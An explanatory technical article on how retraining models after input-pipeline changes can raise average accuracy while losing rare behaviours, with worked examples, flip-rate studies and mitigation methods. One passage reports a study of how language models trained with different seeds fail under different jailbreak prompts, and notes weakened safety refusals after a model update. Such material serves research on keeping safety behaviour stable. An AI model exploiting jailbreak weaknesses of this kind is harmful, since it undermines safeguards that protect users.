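# Hidden behavioral regressions when deployed models are retrained after input pipeline changes

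## How a retrained model can get better on average and worse in rare cases

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make it recognize pedestrians or answer questions, developers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the right answers on training examples. The trained model works on inputs like those in training, such as images from certain cameras, text split in a certain way, or records in a certain format. The input pipeline is everything that produces those inputs, from the sensor or the user's keyboard to the numbers that reach the model.

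Input pipelines change while a model is in service. For example, a carmaker switches to a cheaper camera, a hospital upgrades the software on its X-ray machines, or an AI company adopts a new way of splitting up text. Developers then often retrain the model, either from scratch or starting from the old weights, and run both versions on a set of test cases. If the new version gets more of them right, they have a good argument for releasing it. But the share of right answers is an average, so it can rise even when the new version fails in situations that the old one handled. If those situations are rare, the failures barely lower the average. Some of these situations are far more important than a typical test case, such as a school bus stopped with its lights flashing, or a request for help with a crime, which the old version of a language model would have declined.

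### From the sensor or the keyboard to the model

The camera hardware on a car limits what its pictures can contain, and operators sometimes replace that hardware. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, announced a sixth generation of its driving system with a new 17-megapixel camera, fewer than half as many cameras as before, and new radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser beams). The software now receives different numbers for the same street corner.

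Image processing software turns sensor data into the finished picture by removing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. Its variety is well documented in mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer. Manufacturers tune the processing for the human eye, while AI companies build their products on the processed images because clinics rarely keep the raw ones. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British machines. It found seven machine models, each running between two and seven versions of the image acquisition software. On one machine, a test object had visibly higher contrast after an update, although the exposure was nearly the same.

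The image is then passed on in a file, and the format of that file can also change. A mammogram's file has a header that records how the machine took and processed the image. When Mackenzie and colleagues tried to compare processing settings, they found that each manufacturer puts them in a different field of the header, so a program written for one manufacturer's files can miss the settings in another's.

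In larger systems, the picture may also pass through another model first. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies a system in which an upstream model estimates distances from a pair of camera images and downstream models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. If engineers replace the distance estimator, the detectors receive different inputs even though the cameras and the street are the same.

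Before typed text reaches the model, the software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Even models built on the same base can use different templates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library of language-model software, gives an example of two such models. One expects a pair of tags around the user's message, and the other expects a label for each speaker. Both perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. An earlier Hugging Face post, *Chat Templates* (2023), describes the usual damage from a mismatched format as "severe, silent performance degradation". It is silent because the program keeps running and still produces answers.

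The tokenizer then cuts the wrapped text into tokens and replaces each with a number. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917. A language model receives only these numbers, so a new tokenizer can turn a familiar sentence into an unfamiliar sequence. When Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it also updated the tokenizer, and the same text produced 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

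### Regressions, slices and flips

Software testers call a loss of quality that follows from a change a regression; the glossary of their international certification board, ISTQB (2018), defines the word in roughly those terms. For models a narrower sense is more useful: a regression is a behavior that the old version had and the new version lacks. (The statistical method of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

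Counting regressions requires running both versions on the same cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the relevant terms for image classifiers. A negative flip is a test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test cases, and the positive flip rate is calculated the same way.

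A negative flip can be easy to see in an individual case. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked two generations of the language model Qwen for the loudest animal on Earth. The older one chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. To calculate the negative flip rate, they divide by only the cases the old model got right, rather than by all cases, as is usual. Their figure is therefore higher than Yan and colleagues' would be on the same data, unless the old model made no mistakes.

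Flips have a simple relation to accuracy. Sort *N* test cases into four groups: *A* cases that both versions get right, *B* that only the old version gets right, *C* that only the new version gets right, and *D* that both get wrong. The old accuracy is (*A* + *B*)/*N* and the new accuracy is (*A* + *C*)/*N*. Subtracting the old from the new gives

change in accuracy = (*C* − *B*)/*N* = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

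A gain of one percentage point in accuracy might come from 1% positive flips (inputs the old model got wrong and the new one gets right) and no negative flips (the reverse), or from 11% positive and 10% negative. Large flip rates can occur even when accuracy barely changes. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and had the same accuracy, and found that they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

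The identity also holds within any part of the test set. A slice is a named subset of cases that developers score separately, such as stopped school buses or prompts in one language. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model with high average accuracy can do badly on a coherent slice, and that such slices are hard to find when the cases aren't labeled by group. A loss can therefore stay hidden even when the test set contains the cases that would reveal it.

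### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 100,000 cases, of which 200 belong to a rare slice. Retraining raises the model's accuracy on the common cases from 95% to 96% and lowers its accuracy on the rare ones from 90% to 40%.

| Cases | Number | Old version right | New version right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99,800 | 94,810 (95%) | 95,808 (96%) | +998 |
| Rare | 200 | 180 (90%) | 80 (40%) | −100 |
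| All | 100,000 | 94,990 (94.99%) | 95,888 (95.89%) | +898 |

Overall accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, even though accuracy on the rare cases falls by more than half. The rare cases make up only 0.2% of the test set, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points, while a one-point gain on the common cases raises it by almost one point. Even if the new version had failed all 200 rare cases, its overall accuracy would have been 95.81%, still well above the old version's.

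Suppose that 2,000 cases flipped from right to wrong. Since the total rose by 898, another 2,898 must have flipped the other way. The negative flip rate is 2% and the positive flip rate is about 2.9%. These rates are more informative than the change in accuracy, but they don't show where the problem is. The old version got only 20 rare cases wrong, so at most 20 can have improved, and the slice must contain between 100 and 120 negative flips. The other 1,880 or more are scattered over the common cases. An engineer who examined 50 negative flips at random would expect to find two or three rare cases, and might well see no pattern. A separate score for the slice, 90% before and 40% after, makes the loss obvious, but only if someone thought to define the slice.

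Real updates show the same pattern, usually in milder form. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of a commercial mammography AI on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. Overall, the new version was better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. Among 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the number in the AI's highest risk category rose from 642 to 689, because 58 cancers entered the category and 11 left it. The number did not rise among 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a screening examination that had not led to a cancer diagnosis. It went from 90 to 89, because 23 cancers entered the category and 24 left it.

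### Three kinds of evidence

The claim is that the input pipeline changed and developers retrained the model. Many documented cases include only one of these events, and public records are often vague about whether developers retrained the model. Waymo, for example, writes of generalizing its AI to each vehicle platform, which doesn't establish whether its engineers trained new weights for the new sensors. Labeling each case by which events it documents keeps the different kinds of evidence separate.

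| Label | Input pipeline | Model | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Changed | Retrained | Direct |
| (b) | Changed | Kept | About the effect of new inputs |
| (c) | Kept | Changed, or another component changed | About the effect of updates as such |

The experiment by Wu and colleagues belongs under (a). They lowered the distance estimator's error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors on the new estimates, but one car detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (higher is better). Retraining on input with lower error therefore did not guarantee that a detector would keep its old performance. However, this was a drop in the detector's overall score, so it provides little evidence about rare cases.

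When both the input and the model change, the cause of a regression may remain unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer and accepts images more than three times as large as earlier Claude models did. Anthropic reported that it did better than its predecessor on a range of benchmarks, but described it as "modestly weaker" on some safety measures, such as avoiding overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Much else changed too, and the company does not connect the weakness to the tokenizer or the images. A test of whether the input change caused the weakness would compare Opus 4.7 with a model retrained in the same way on the old input. Companies seldom publish such comparisons, if they make them.

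Under (b), developers leave the model unchanged but its input changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of Google's mammography AI on images from an older and a newer X-ray machine by the same manufacturer. The AI flagged 6.3% of women for follow-up on the older machine and 10.9% on the newer. The two machines imaged different women, so the gap does not show how many individual results would flip, but it suggests that a seemingly routine hardware change can alter a model's behavior considerably. For (a), this indicates how much retraining has to repair, but the comparison did not test retraining itself. Retraining might remove the whole effect, or remove it for common cases but not for rare ones, of which the new training data may contain few examples.

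Losing a relevant input does not always change the final answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines language models that answer questions from passages supplied by a search component. In one test, replacing the search component lost the relevant passage for 143 questions. The language model had already been answering 119 of those questions wrongly. It had answered the other 24 correctly, but got all 24 wrong with the new passages. Counting all 143 damaged inputs as lost answers would have overstated the loss almost sixfold.

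Under (c), the input stays the same, but the model or some other component changes, such as the software that turns a detected obstacle into braking. Larsen and colleagues' mammography comparison is one example. Another is the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 that changed the answer from blue whale to howler monkey, since both models use the same tokenizer. These cases provide a baseline. If updates cause negative flips when the input is fixed, then some of the flips in any case under (a) would probably have happened without the input change. But these cases cannot capture the effect of losing information that the new pipeline no longer delivers. For example, once the radar is gone, retraining on camera images cannot recover a radar echo.

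Sheng and Lu tested both kinds of update. Most kept the old tokenizer, but the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 falls under (a) because it replaced a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with one of 128,256. Llama 3's average accuracy was also 29 points higher in their tests, so its flips are weak evidence of the tokenizer's effect.

Adding a loss measured under (b) to one measured under (c) doesn't give a reliable estimate for (a), because the two effects interact. Retraining can undo some of what a new input breaks, and it can also discard a skill that would have survived the new input if the developers had kept the old weights. Cases under (b) and (c) make a regression under (a) more or less plausible, but its size has to be measured in cases where both changes happened.

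## Why retraining changes behavior nobody meant to change

Retraining searches for weights that do well on the training examples. Unless developers add a comparison with the old version, that search does not reward the new version for keeping an old behavior. The behavior survives only if the new data and the new input happen to produce it again, and if the rest of the system still responds to it. This can fail in at least five ways. Several can occur in the same update, but they need different repairs, so it matters which one caused a behavior to be lost.

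### Many models fit the training data equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on fresh data from the same source. Such models can still differ on other inputs. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model fitted to early case numbers, which grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with five infectious days produces the same early growth as a rate of 0.2 with ten infectious days, since 0.3 − 1/5 and 0.2 − 1/10 both equal 0.1. Depending on where the fitting procedure started, it returned different pairs of values that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

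Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

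Another of their experiments is closer to a change of input pipeline. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their last training stage. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of those images doesn't fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). This is evidence of kind (b), since nobody retrained the models for the new camera.

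Researchers have since found similar variation in language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions converged on frequent tokens but ended up further apart on infrequent ones than they had been before training, even though every model kept improving on average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report that for some abilities the scores of different seeds fall into two groups, one high and one low. If six in ten training runs produce a certain rare behavior, a model that has it will lose it four times in ten when retrained from scratch, even if the input stays the same.

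Safety behavior also varies between training runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared two models' refusal rates across prompts meant to defeat their safety training. The rates correlated at 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run (the first stage of training, on general text), but only at 0.811 when the models came from separate runs on the same data with different seeds. Repeating a run with its original seed produced a model hardly more like the original than a new seed did, because small differences in hardware and software were enough to change the outcome of training. Retraining from the old weights therefore looks much safer than starting from scratch for a developer who wants to keep the old model's refusals.

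To find out whether underspecification caused a model to lose a behavior, developers can retrain on the new input several times with different random seeds. If only some of the resulting models lose the behavior, while their average scores are about equal, the training data did not determine whether it would be kept. If all of them lose it, chance is unlikely to be the cause. This test takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating beforehand how many predictions an update will flip, by studying possible replacement models that perform about equally well.

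### The new input no longer separates two situations

Suppose that a car's software must decide whether to brake for a dark patch on the road, which is either a hazard or a harmless shadow. Braking for a shadow costs 1 unit and failing to brake for a hazard costs 500. If the probability of a hazard is *p*, braking costs 1 − *p* on average and not braking costs 500*p*. Braking is worthwhile when

500*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/501, or about 0.2%.

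The old sensor gave different readings for hazards and shadows. The new one gives both the same reading, and among the patches that produce this reading 0.1% are hazards. That is below the threshold. Over 100,000 such patches, 100 of them hazards, the possible policies cost:

| Sensor and policy | Hazards missed | Needless braking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensor, brake for hazards only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
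| New sensor, always brake | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| New sensor, brake half the time at random | 50 | 49,950 | 74,950 |
| New sensor, never brake | 100 | 0 | 50,000 |

With the new sensor, the best policy misses every hazard in the group. Training has still worked correctly, because these are the right decisions given the costs and the sensor's reading. They are also 99.9% accurate. If the new sensor reduces costs elsewhere by more than 50,000 units, for example by working better at night, the average cost falls and the update looks like an improvement.

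Raising the penalty for misses would not restore the old behavior either, because the developers can choose which error the car makes but can't avoid both. At a penalty of 2,000 units per miss, the threshold drops to 1/2001, and the best policy is to brake for every shadow.

The general result goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, and *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the new reading is a degraded version of the old one, meaning that some process, possibly random, turns old readings into new ones. Anyone with the old reading can apply that process and then follow any policy designed for the new reading, so the best policy for the new reading cannot be better than the best policy for the old. It can be worse by at most the largest possible loss multiplied by the error rate of the best attempt to reconstruct the old reading from the new. In the braking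 example, the best reconstruction is to report a shadow every time. This is wrong for only 0.1% of the patches, but those patches are hazards, so the resulting loss can still be large. The limit is 500 × 0.1%, or 0.5 units per patch, which is exactly the loss in the table.

Most new sensors add some information and remove some, so the total amount of information is a poor guide to how useful they are for a given task. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision problem with three possible situations, in one of which the choice of action makes no difference. One signal carries more information overall, but much of it identifies that unimportant situation. The best policy using this signal earns an average reward of 3/8, compared with 1/2 for the best policy using the less informative signal. Blackwell's theorem also implies that if no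 processing of the new reading can reproduce the old one, even statistically, the old reading was strictly better for some task, though that task may not matter in practice.

The theorem is about the best possible policy, and real models fall short of it, so a model that handled a noisy signal badly may improve when developers remove the signal. Tesla removed radar from its cars, but that alone does not show that the cars lost any particular ability. To show that, engineers would need to record the same scenes with both sensors and train a model to tell the two situations apart using only the new readings. If any model succeeds, the information is still there. Repeated failures by strong models would suggest that it is gone, though a better model might still find a difference. The model should also receive everything that the deployed system receives, because situations that look identical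 in one frame can differ across a sequence of images.

### The old examples do not carry over

The new input may contain all the necessary information, but the developers may lack the examples the model needs to learn to use it. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations, illustrates how hard such examples are to replace. An automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the available driving data, and human reviewers reduced this to 0.03% by discarding false finds. At that rate, a car with new sensors would have to drive about 3,300 miles to record one useful mile, counting all kinds of unusual situations together.

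Whether old recordings remain usable depends on what the operator saved. A company that kept its training text can run a new tokenizer on it and lose nothing. Images are harder to convert because software can reduce a sharp image to a coarser one, but it cannot recover detail that the old camera never recorded or show what lay outside its field of view. Mammography clinics rarely keep the raw images, as Mackenzie and colleagues noted, so nobody can apply new image processing to most old examinations.

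Even small changes in hardware may matter. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) cites an experiment that found a performance gap between two types of vehicle fitted with the same set of sensors. The effect is hard to study with the usual public driving datasets because each comes from a fixed arrangement of sensors. A simulator can show the same scene through several arrangements with everything else unchanged.

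Developers can test this mechanism on the old pipeline by deleting the rare examples that the conversion would lose, retraining on the rest, and checking whether the model still shows the behavior. If it doesn't, the missing examples are enough to explain the loss. If it does, the model can learn the behavior from other examples, and the cause probably lies elsewhere. Restoring the behavior by collecting new recordings of the same situations would be even stronger evidence that the missing examples were the cause.

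### Rare cases count for little in the average

Training usually minimizes the average error over all examples, so a slice with 0.2% of the data has as little weight in training as in a test score. Lowering the error on the slice by one unit reduces the overall average as much as lowering the error on the common cases by about 0.002 units. When a model cannot do both, training favors the common cases unless the improvement on them is tiny.

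Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, show how abrupt this tradeoff can be. They trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts the models could recall. A model with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers) recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and began to improve only above 30%. At 20%, recall stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses where it lowers the average error most. Below a critical share of the data, by their account, storing the biographies lowers that error less than using the same capacity for the web text.

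These thresholds do not carry over directly to a slice that makes up 0.2% of the data. The small model had to learn 320,000 biographies, while a rule about stopping for flashing lights may take up very little capacity. Rare cases also influence training more as the common ones become easy. If the average error is 0.05 on the common cases and 2 on the slice, the slice contributes 0.004 to an overall average of about 0.054, or about 7%.

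A slice's small weight doesn't explain a regression by itself, since the slice may have counted for just as little when the old version learned the behavior. Something must also have changed. Perhaps the new recordings contain fewer rare cases, or the new dataset lacks examples that engineers added to the old one after a failure.

Developers can test whether low weight caused the regression by giving the slice more weight, for example by showing its examples ten times as often, and retraining with everything else unchanged. If the behavior returns, low weight was probably the cause. But this test can mislead when the new input has lost information. In the braking example, counting each hazard five times raises the apparent hazard probability from 0.1% to about 0.5%, which is above the threshold. The retrained car would then score perfectly on that slice by braking for all 100 hazards, but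 it would also brake for all 99,900 shadows. Developers therefore need to score the harmless look-alikes along with the hazards.

### The rest of the system expects the old outputs

Other components usually process a model's output before it reaches the brakes or the user. A threshold turns a score into a decision, a planner turns detected objects into a path, and a filter blocks some answers. Engineers tuned these components to the old model. Suppose the old model gave stopped school buses a score of about 0.7, and the car stops for anything above 0.6. A new model might score everything lower, giving the buses 0.55. The car would then no longer stop for them, even if the new model were better at telling buses from other objects. The recall of driverless taxis over stopped school buses, which followed a software release, is a real example of a problem in these later components.

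The idea that machine-learning components are entangled in this way comes from Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, who called it "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), an expanded version of a 2014 workshop paper. They first described it within a single model, where changing one input may change the weights of all the others after retraining. They then extended the point to whole systems. When an input signal has been slightly wrong for a long time, the model that uses it has probably adjusted to the error, so correcting the signal can do harm. The engineers who correct it may not know which systems depend on it, because other teams can read it from a log without telling anyone. A threshold set by hand may also be wrong as soon as the model behind it changes.

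Retuning or retraining the later parts doesn't always fix the problem. In Wu and colleagues' driving experiment, the car detector got worse despite retraining, which they trace to distant objects. The new distance estimator was more accurate within 20 meters, but beyond that the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most cars are relatively far away. The test included only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new estimator was better, yet one pedestrian detector's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. This detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed them from the training data, the detector did benefit from the better distances, scoring 34.20 with the new estimator and 30.53 with the old one.

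To test for this kind of mismatch, engineers can record the model's raw output alongside the system's final action. If the raw scores separate the rare cases from the rest as well as before, and a new threshold restores the behavior, the model has not lost its ability to detect those cases. If the scores no longer separate them, changing the threshold won't help. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies how to prevent such mismatches when updating the perception part of a driving system, so that it stays compatible with the policy that acts on its output.

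### Whether larger models and more data help

Underspecification is only partly a problem of small models with too little data. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier trained on much more data. On average, two BiT copies disagreed on 6.4% of the ordinary test images, compared with 16.0% for two ResNet-50 copies. On a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, they disagreed on 25.3%, compared with 50.9% for ResNet-50. But all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of scale. When the researchers altered the contrast of the images, accuracy varied more among the BiT copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

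The evidence from language models is also mixed. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied fifty pretraining runs and found them highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple repetition task in models from the same family. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Fehlauer and colleagues likewise found that, late in training, agreement between models grows faster at larger sizes. Chang and colleagues, however, found that size had little effect on the consistency of refusals. The correlation between separate pretraining runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. All of these models are tiny by current standards,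 and the trends may not continue at larger sizes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models, including commercial ones. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, which suggests that capable models are becoming more alike. But the measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out negative flips.

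A larger model trained on more data cannot recover information lost from the input. It would come closer to the best policy for the new reading, which in the braking example misses every hazard. Only a change in the input can help, such as another sensor or a longer sequence of images.

More data helps with lost examples if it is the right data, and generated data may fill part of the gap. Waymo (2024) wrote that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed" to train and validate its sixth-generation system. Waymo (2026) describes using its simulator to generate rare scenes that its cars never encountered, including lidar output for its own sensors. These are a company's descriptions of its own methods, and they don't establish that any particular rare behavior survived the hardware change. *OpenLongTail* (2026) provides a more informative kind of comparison. It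 adds either real or synthesized multi-camera recordings of rare events to a driving model's training data, then tests the resulting models in simulation.

When the problem is a slice's low weight in the training data, larger models help, but more data may not. Gu and colleagues found that the critical share falls as models grow. But a developer who doubles the common data without adding to the slice reduces the slice's share from 0.2% to 0.1%. One of their remedies is to keep only some of the biographies, so that each appears more often and the model memorizes more biographies in total.

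When a larger model replaces an older one, any threshold that someone chose for the older model stays in place. A larger model can replace several separate parts, which leaves fewer places for a mismatch, but Wu and colleagues point out that training the parts jointly is often impractical when different teams or companies own them. Even a system built around large models may keep separate components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large models that train smaller ones for use in the car, followed by a separate validation layer that checks the path the model proposes. Such a layer can catch a new model's mistakes, but engineers also have to check the layer against the new model's outputs.

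## Experiments on model updates where the input stays the same

Since 2020, researchers have measured, and tried to reduce, the number of negative flips an update causes when the input pipeline stays the same. Their experiments cover image classifiers, text classifiers and language models. These experiments belong under (c) and provide the baseline for judging flips after an input change.

### Flip rates between image classifiers

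Yan and colleagues paired publicly available image classifiers of different ages as old and new versions and ran both on the same standard test photographs. Every replacement produced negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. When the far more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, a network from 2012, negative flips still made up 3% of the images. In many pairs, the negative flip rate was of the same order of magnitude as the gain in accuracy.

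They also trained a small network, ResNet-18, twice on the same images. The two copies had almost the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the negative flip rate between them was 6.44%. If the copies had made their mistakes independently, the expected rate would have been 0.6976 × 0.3029, or 21.1%, because the first was right on 69.76% of the images and the second was wrong on 30.29%. The measured rate was about 30% of that, so the copies tended to fail on the same images, though there were many exceptions.

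Starting both copies from the same pretrained weights did not remove the problem. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, the predictions for 7.77% of the test images still changed from right to wrong.

### Training the new version to match the old one's right answers

Yan and colleagues' remedy, positive-congruent training, adds a comparison with the old version. In its most effective form, training minimizes

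loss = Σ [ −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + *λ* (*α* + *βc*) · ½‖*z*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) − *z*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)‖² ],

where the sum runs over the training images *x* with their correct labels *y*. The new version gives the correct label the probability *p*(*y* | *x*). The vectors *z*<sub>new</sub> and *z*<sub>old</sub> contain the two versions' raw scores for every class, and *c* is 1 if the old version classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not.

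The first term penalizes wrong answers, as in ordinary training. The second term penalizes any difference between the new version's scores and the old version's. In the second term, every image has weight *α*, images the old version got right have an additional weight *β*, and *λ* scales the whole term. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, an image the old version got right counts six times as much in the second term as one it got wrong.

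| Training of the second ResNet-18 | *α* | *β* | Error | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Compare only where the old version was right | 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Compare equally on all images | 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Compare on all, with more weight where it was right | 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| The same with far more weight | 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

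Ignoring the old version's mistakes works poorly. Yan and colleagues think this is because the new network has to learn the old one's behavior from all the images before it can reliably reproduce the right answers.

The best setting lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points here, but the loss can be much larger when the new version should be a large improvement. In one test, the new version was a bigger network with twice as much training data. Ordinary training lowered the error from 35.3% to 23.8%, with 3.56% negative flips. Positive-congruent training reduced the flips to 2.44% but lowered the error only to 27.9%, losing about a third of the improvement. Presumably, training a much stronger new version to match a weak old one limits how much it can improve.

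Averaging many networks reduced flips further. When the old and new versions each averaged 16 ResNet-18 copies, the negative flip rate was 1.70%, and accuracy also improved. But every prediction then requires running 16 networks, which Yan and colleagues considered impractical for large systems.

### Blending the old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied a more routine update, in which developers obtain more labeled examples and retrain. They used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to sort short texts into categories, and repeated each experiment ten times. Their method trains the new version starting from the old version's weights, then takes a weighted average of the two:

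*θ*<sub>blend</sub> = *αθ*<sub>old</sub> + (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>new</sub>.

Here *θ* is all the weights of a version, and *α* is now the old version's share of the average. The table gives accuracy followed by the negative flip rate.

| Task | Retrained from RoBERTa's weights | Retrained from the old version's weights | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 2.8% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
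| Banking questions | 86.2%, 3.0% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
| News topics | 88.0%, 3.4% | 88.3%, 2.4% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Starting from the old weights removed some of the flips, and blending removed more. The blend lost 0.7 points of accuracy on the banking questions compared with retraining from RoBERTa's weights, and nothing on the other two tasks. Blending needs no additional training, and developers can choose *α* after training. Competing methods that hold the weights near their old values during training took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long. Averaging 16 new versions before blending lowered the flip rates to between 0.6% and 0.9%, but required 16 times as much training.

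The method failed in one of six experiments. When the update added a fourth news topic, the blend had 3.6% negative flips, compared with 3.5% for retraining from RoBERTa's weights. The method also depends on starting the retraining from the old version. A version retrained from RoBERTa's weights ended up about three times as far from the old one, and most blends of those two had low accuracy.

### New categories and newly labeled examples

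Flips are more common when an update adds classes. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an old classifier on half of a dataset's classes and a new one on all of them. With ordinary training, 9.15% of the test images from the old classes flipped from right to wrong on ImageNet (1,000 classes), and 14.04% did on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images). New classes can compete with similar old ones. In a smaller demonstration, adding dogs interfered with recognizing cats.

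Their remedy adds a constant to the raw score of every new class during training. This gives the new classes a lead, so training has to raise the scores of the old classes further to classify their examples correctly. Developers drop the constant after training, and the old classes keep the extra margin. On its own, this step makes the new classes harder to recognize, so the method also compares the network's scores with those of the old version and of a reference version trained normally on all classes.

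The version with the better overall accuracy cut the flip rate to 6.09% on ImageNet and 9.26% on CIFAR-100. Its overall error on ImageNet was 32.76%, slightly lower than the 32.88% from ordinary training. The method takes more computation because developers must also train the reference network and search for a suitable *k*. The best value was 4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet.

In active learning, a program repeatedly selects unlabeled examples for people to label, and developers retrain the model on the enlarged set. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) measured flips between successive rounds. On CINIC-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 53.8% with 5,248 labeled images to 63.5% with 20,608, but the negative flip rate per round fell only from 11.4% to 10.1%. On CIFAR-100, the rate rose over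 the rounds even though accuracy improved.

They also tried to select images that had probably flipped from right to wrong since the previous round. At 20,608 images, this lowered the flip rate from 10.1% to 8.9% and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. To estimate which changed answers are wrong, the method requires a separate labeled set equal in size to 1% of the original training data for CINIC-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100. With some other selection rules, the benefit was small or absent.

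### Lost resistance to attacks

An update can also make a model lose a behavior that ordinary test images do not reveal, such as resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers designed to resist such attacks. They allowed each color value to change by at most 8 of 255 levels and searched for a successful attack on each version separately. A robustness negative flip is an image on which the search fails against the old version but succeeds against the new one.

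Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips, meaning they became vulnerable to attack after the update. In one update, the share of vulnerable images fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of the images were newly vulnerable.

Across ten updates with high rates of robustness flips, positive-congruent training reduced ordinary negative flips by 1.58 points on average and improved ordinary accuracy, but it raised the share of images open to attack by 15 points and robustness flips by 11. In the worst case, 84% of the images were open to attack, up from about 41% when the developers simply swapped in the new classifier. The training's comparison used only unaltered images, so it did not reward the resistance to attack that the new classifier already had. A method that preserves one tested behavior can therefore damage another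 that the comparison leaves out.

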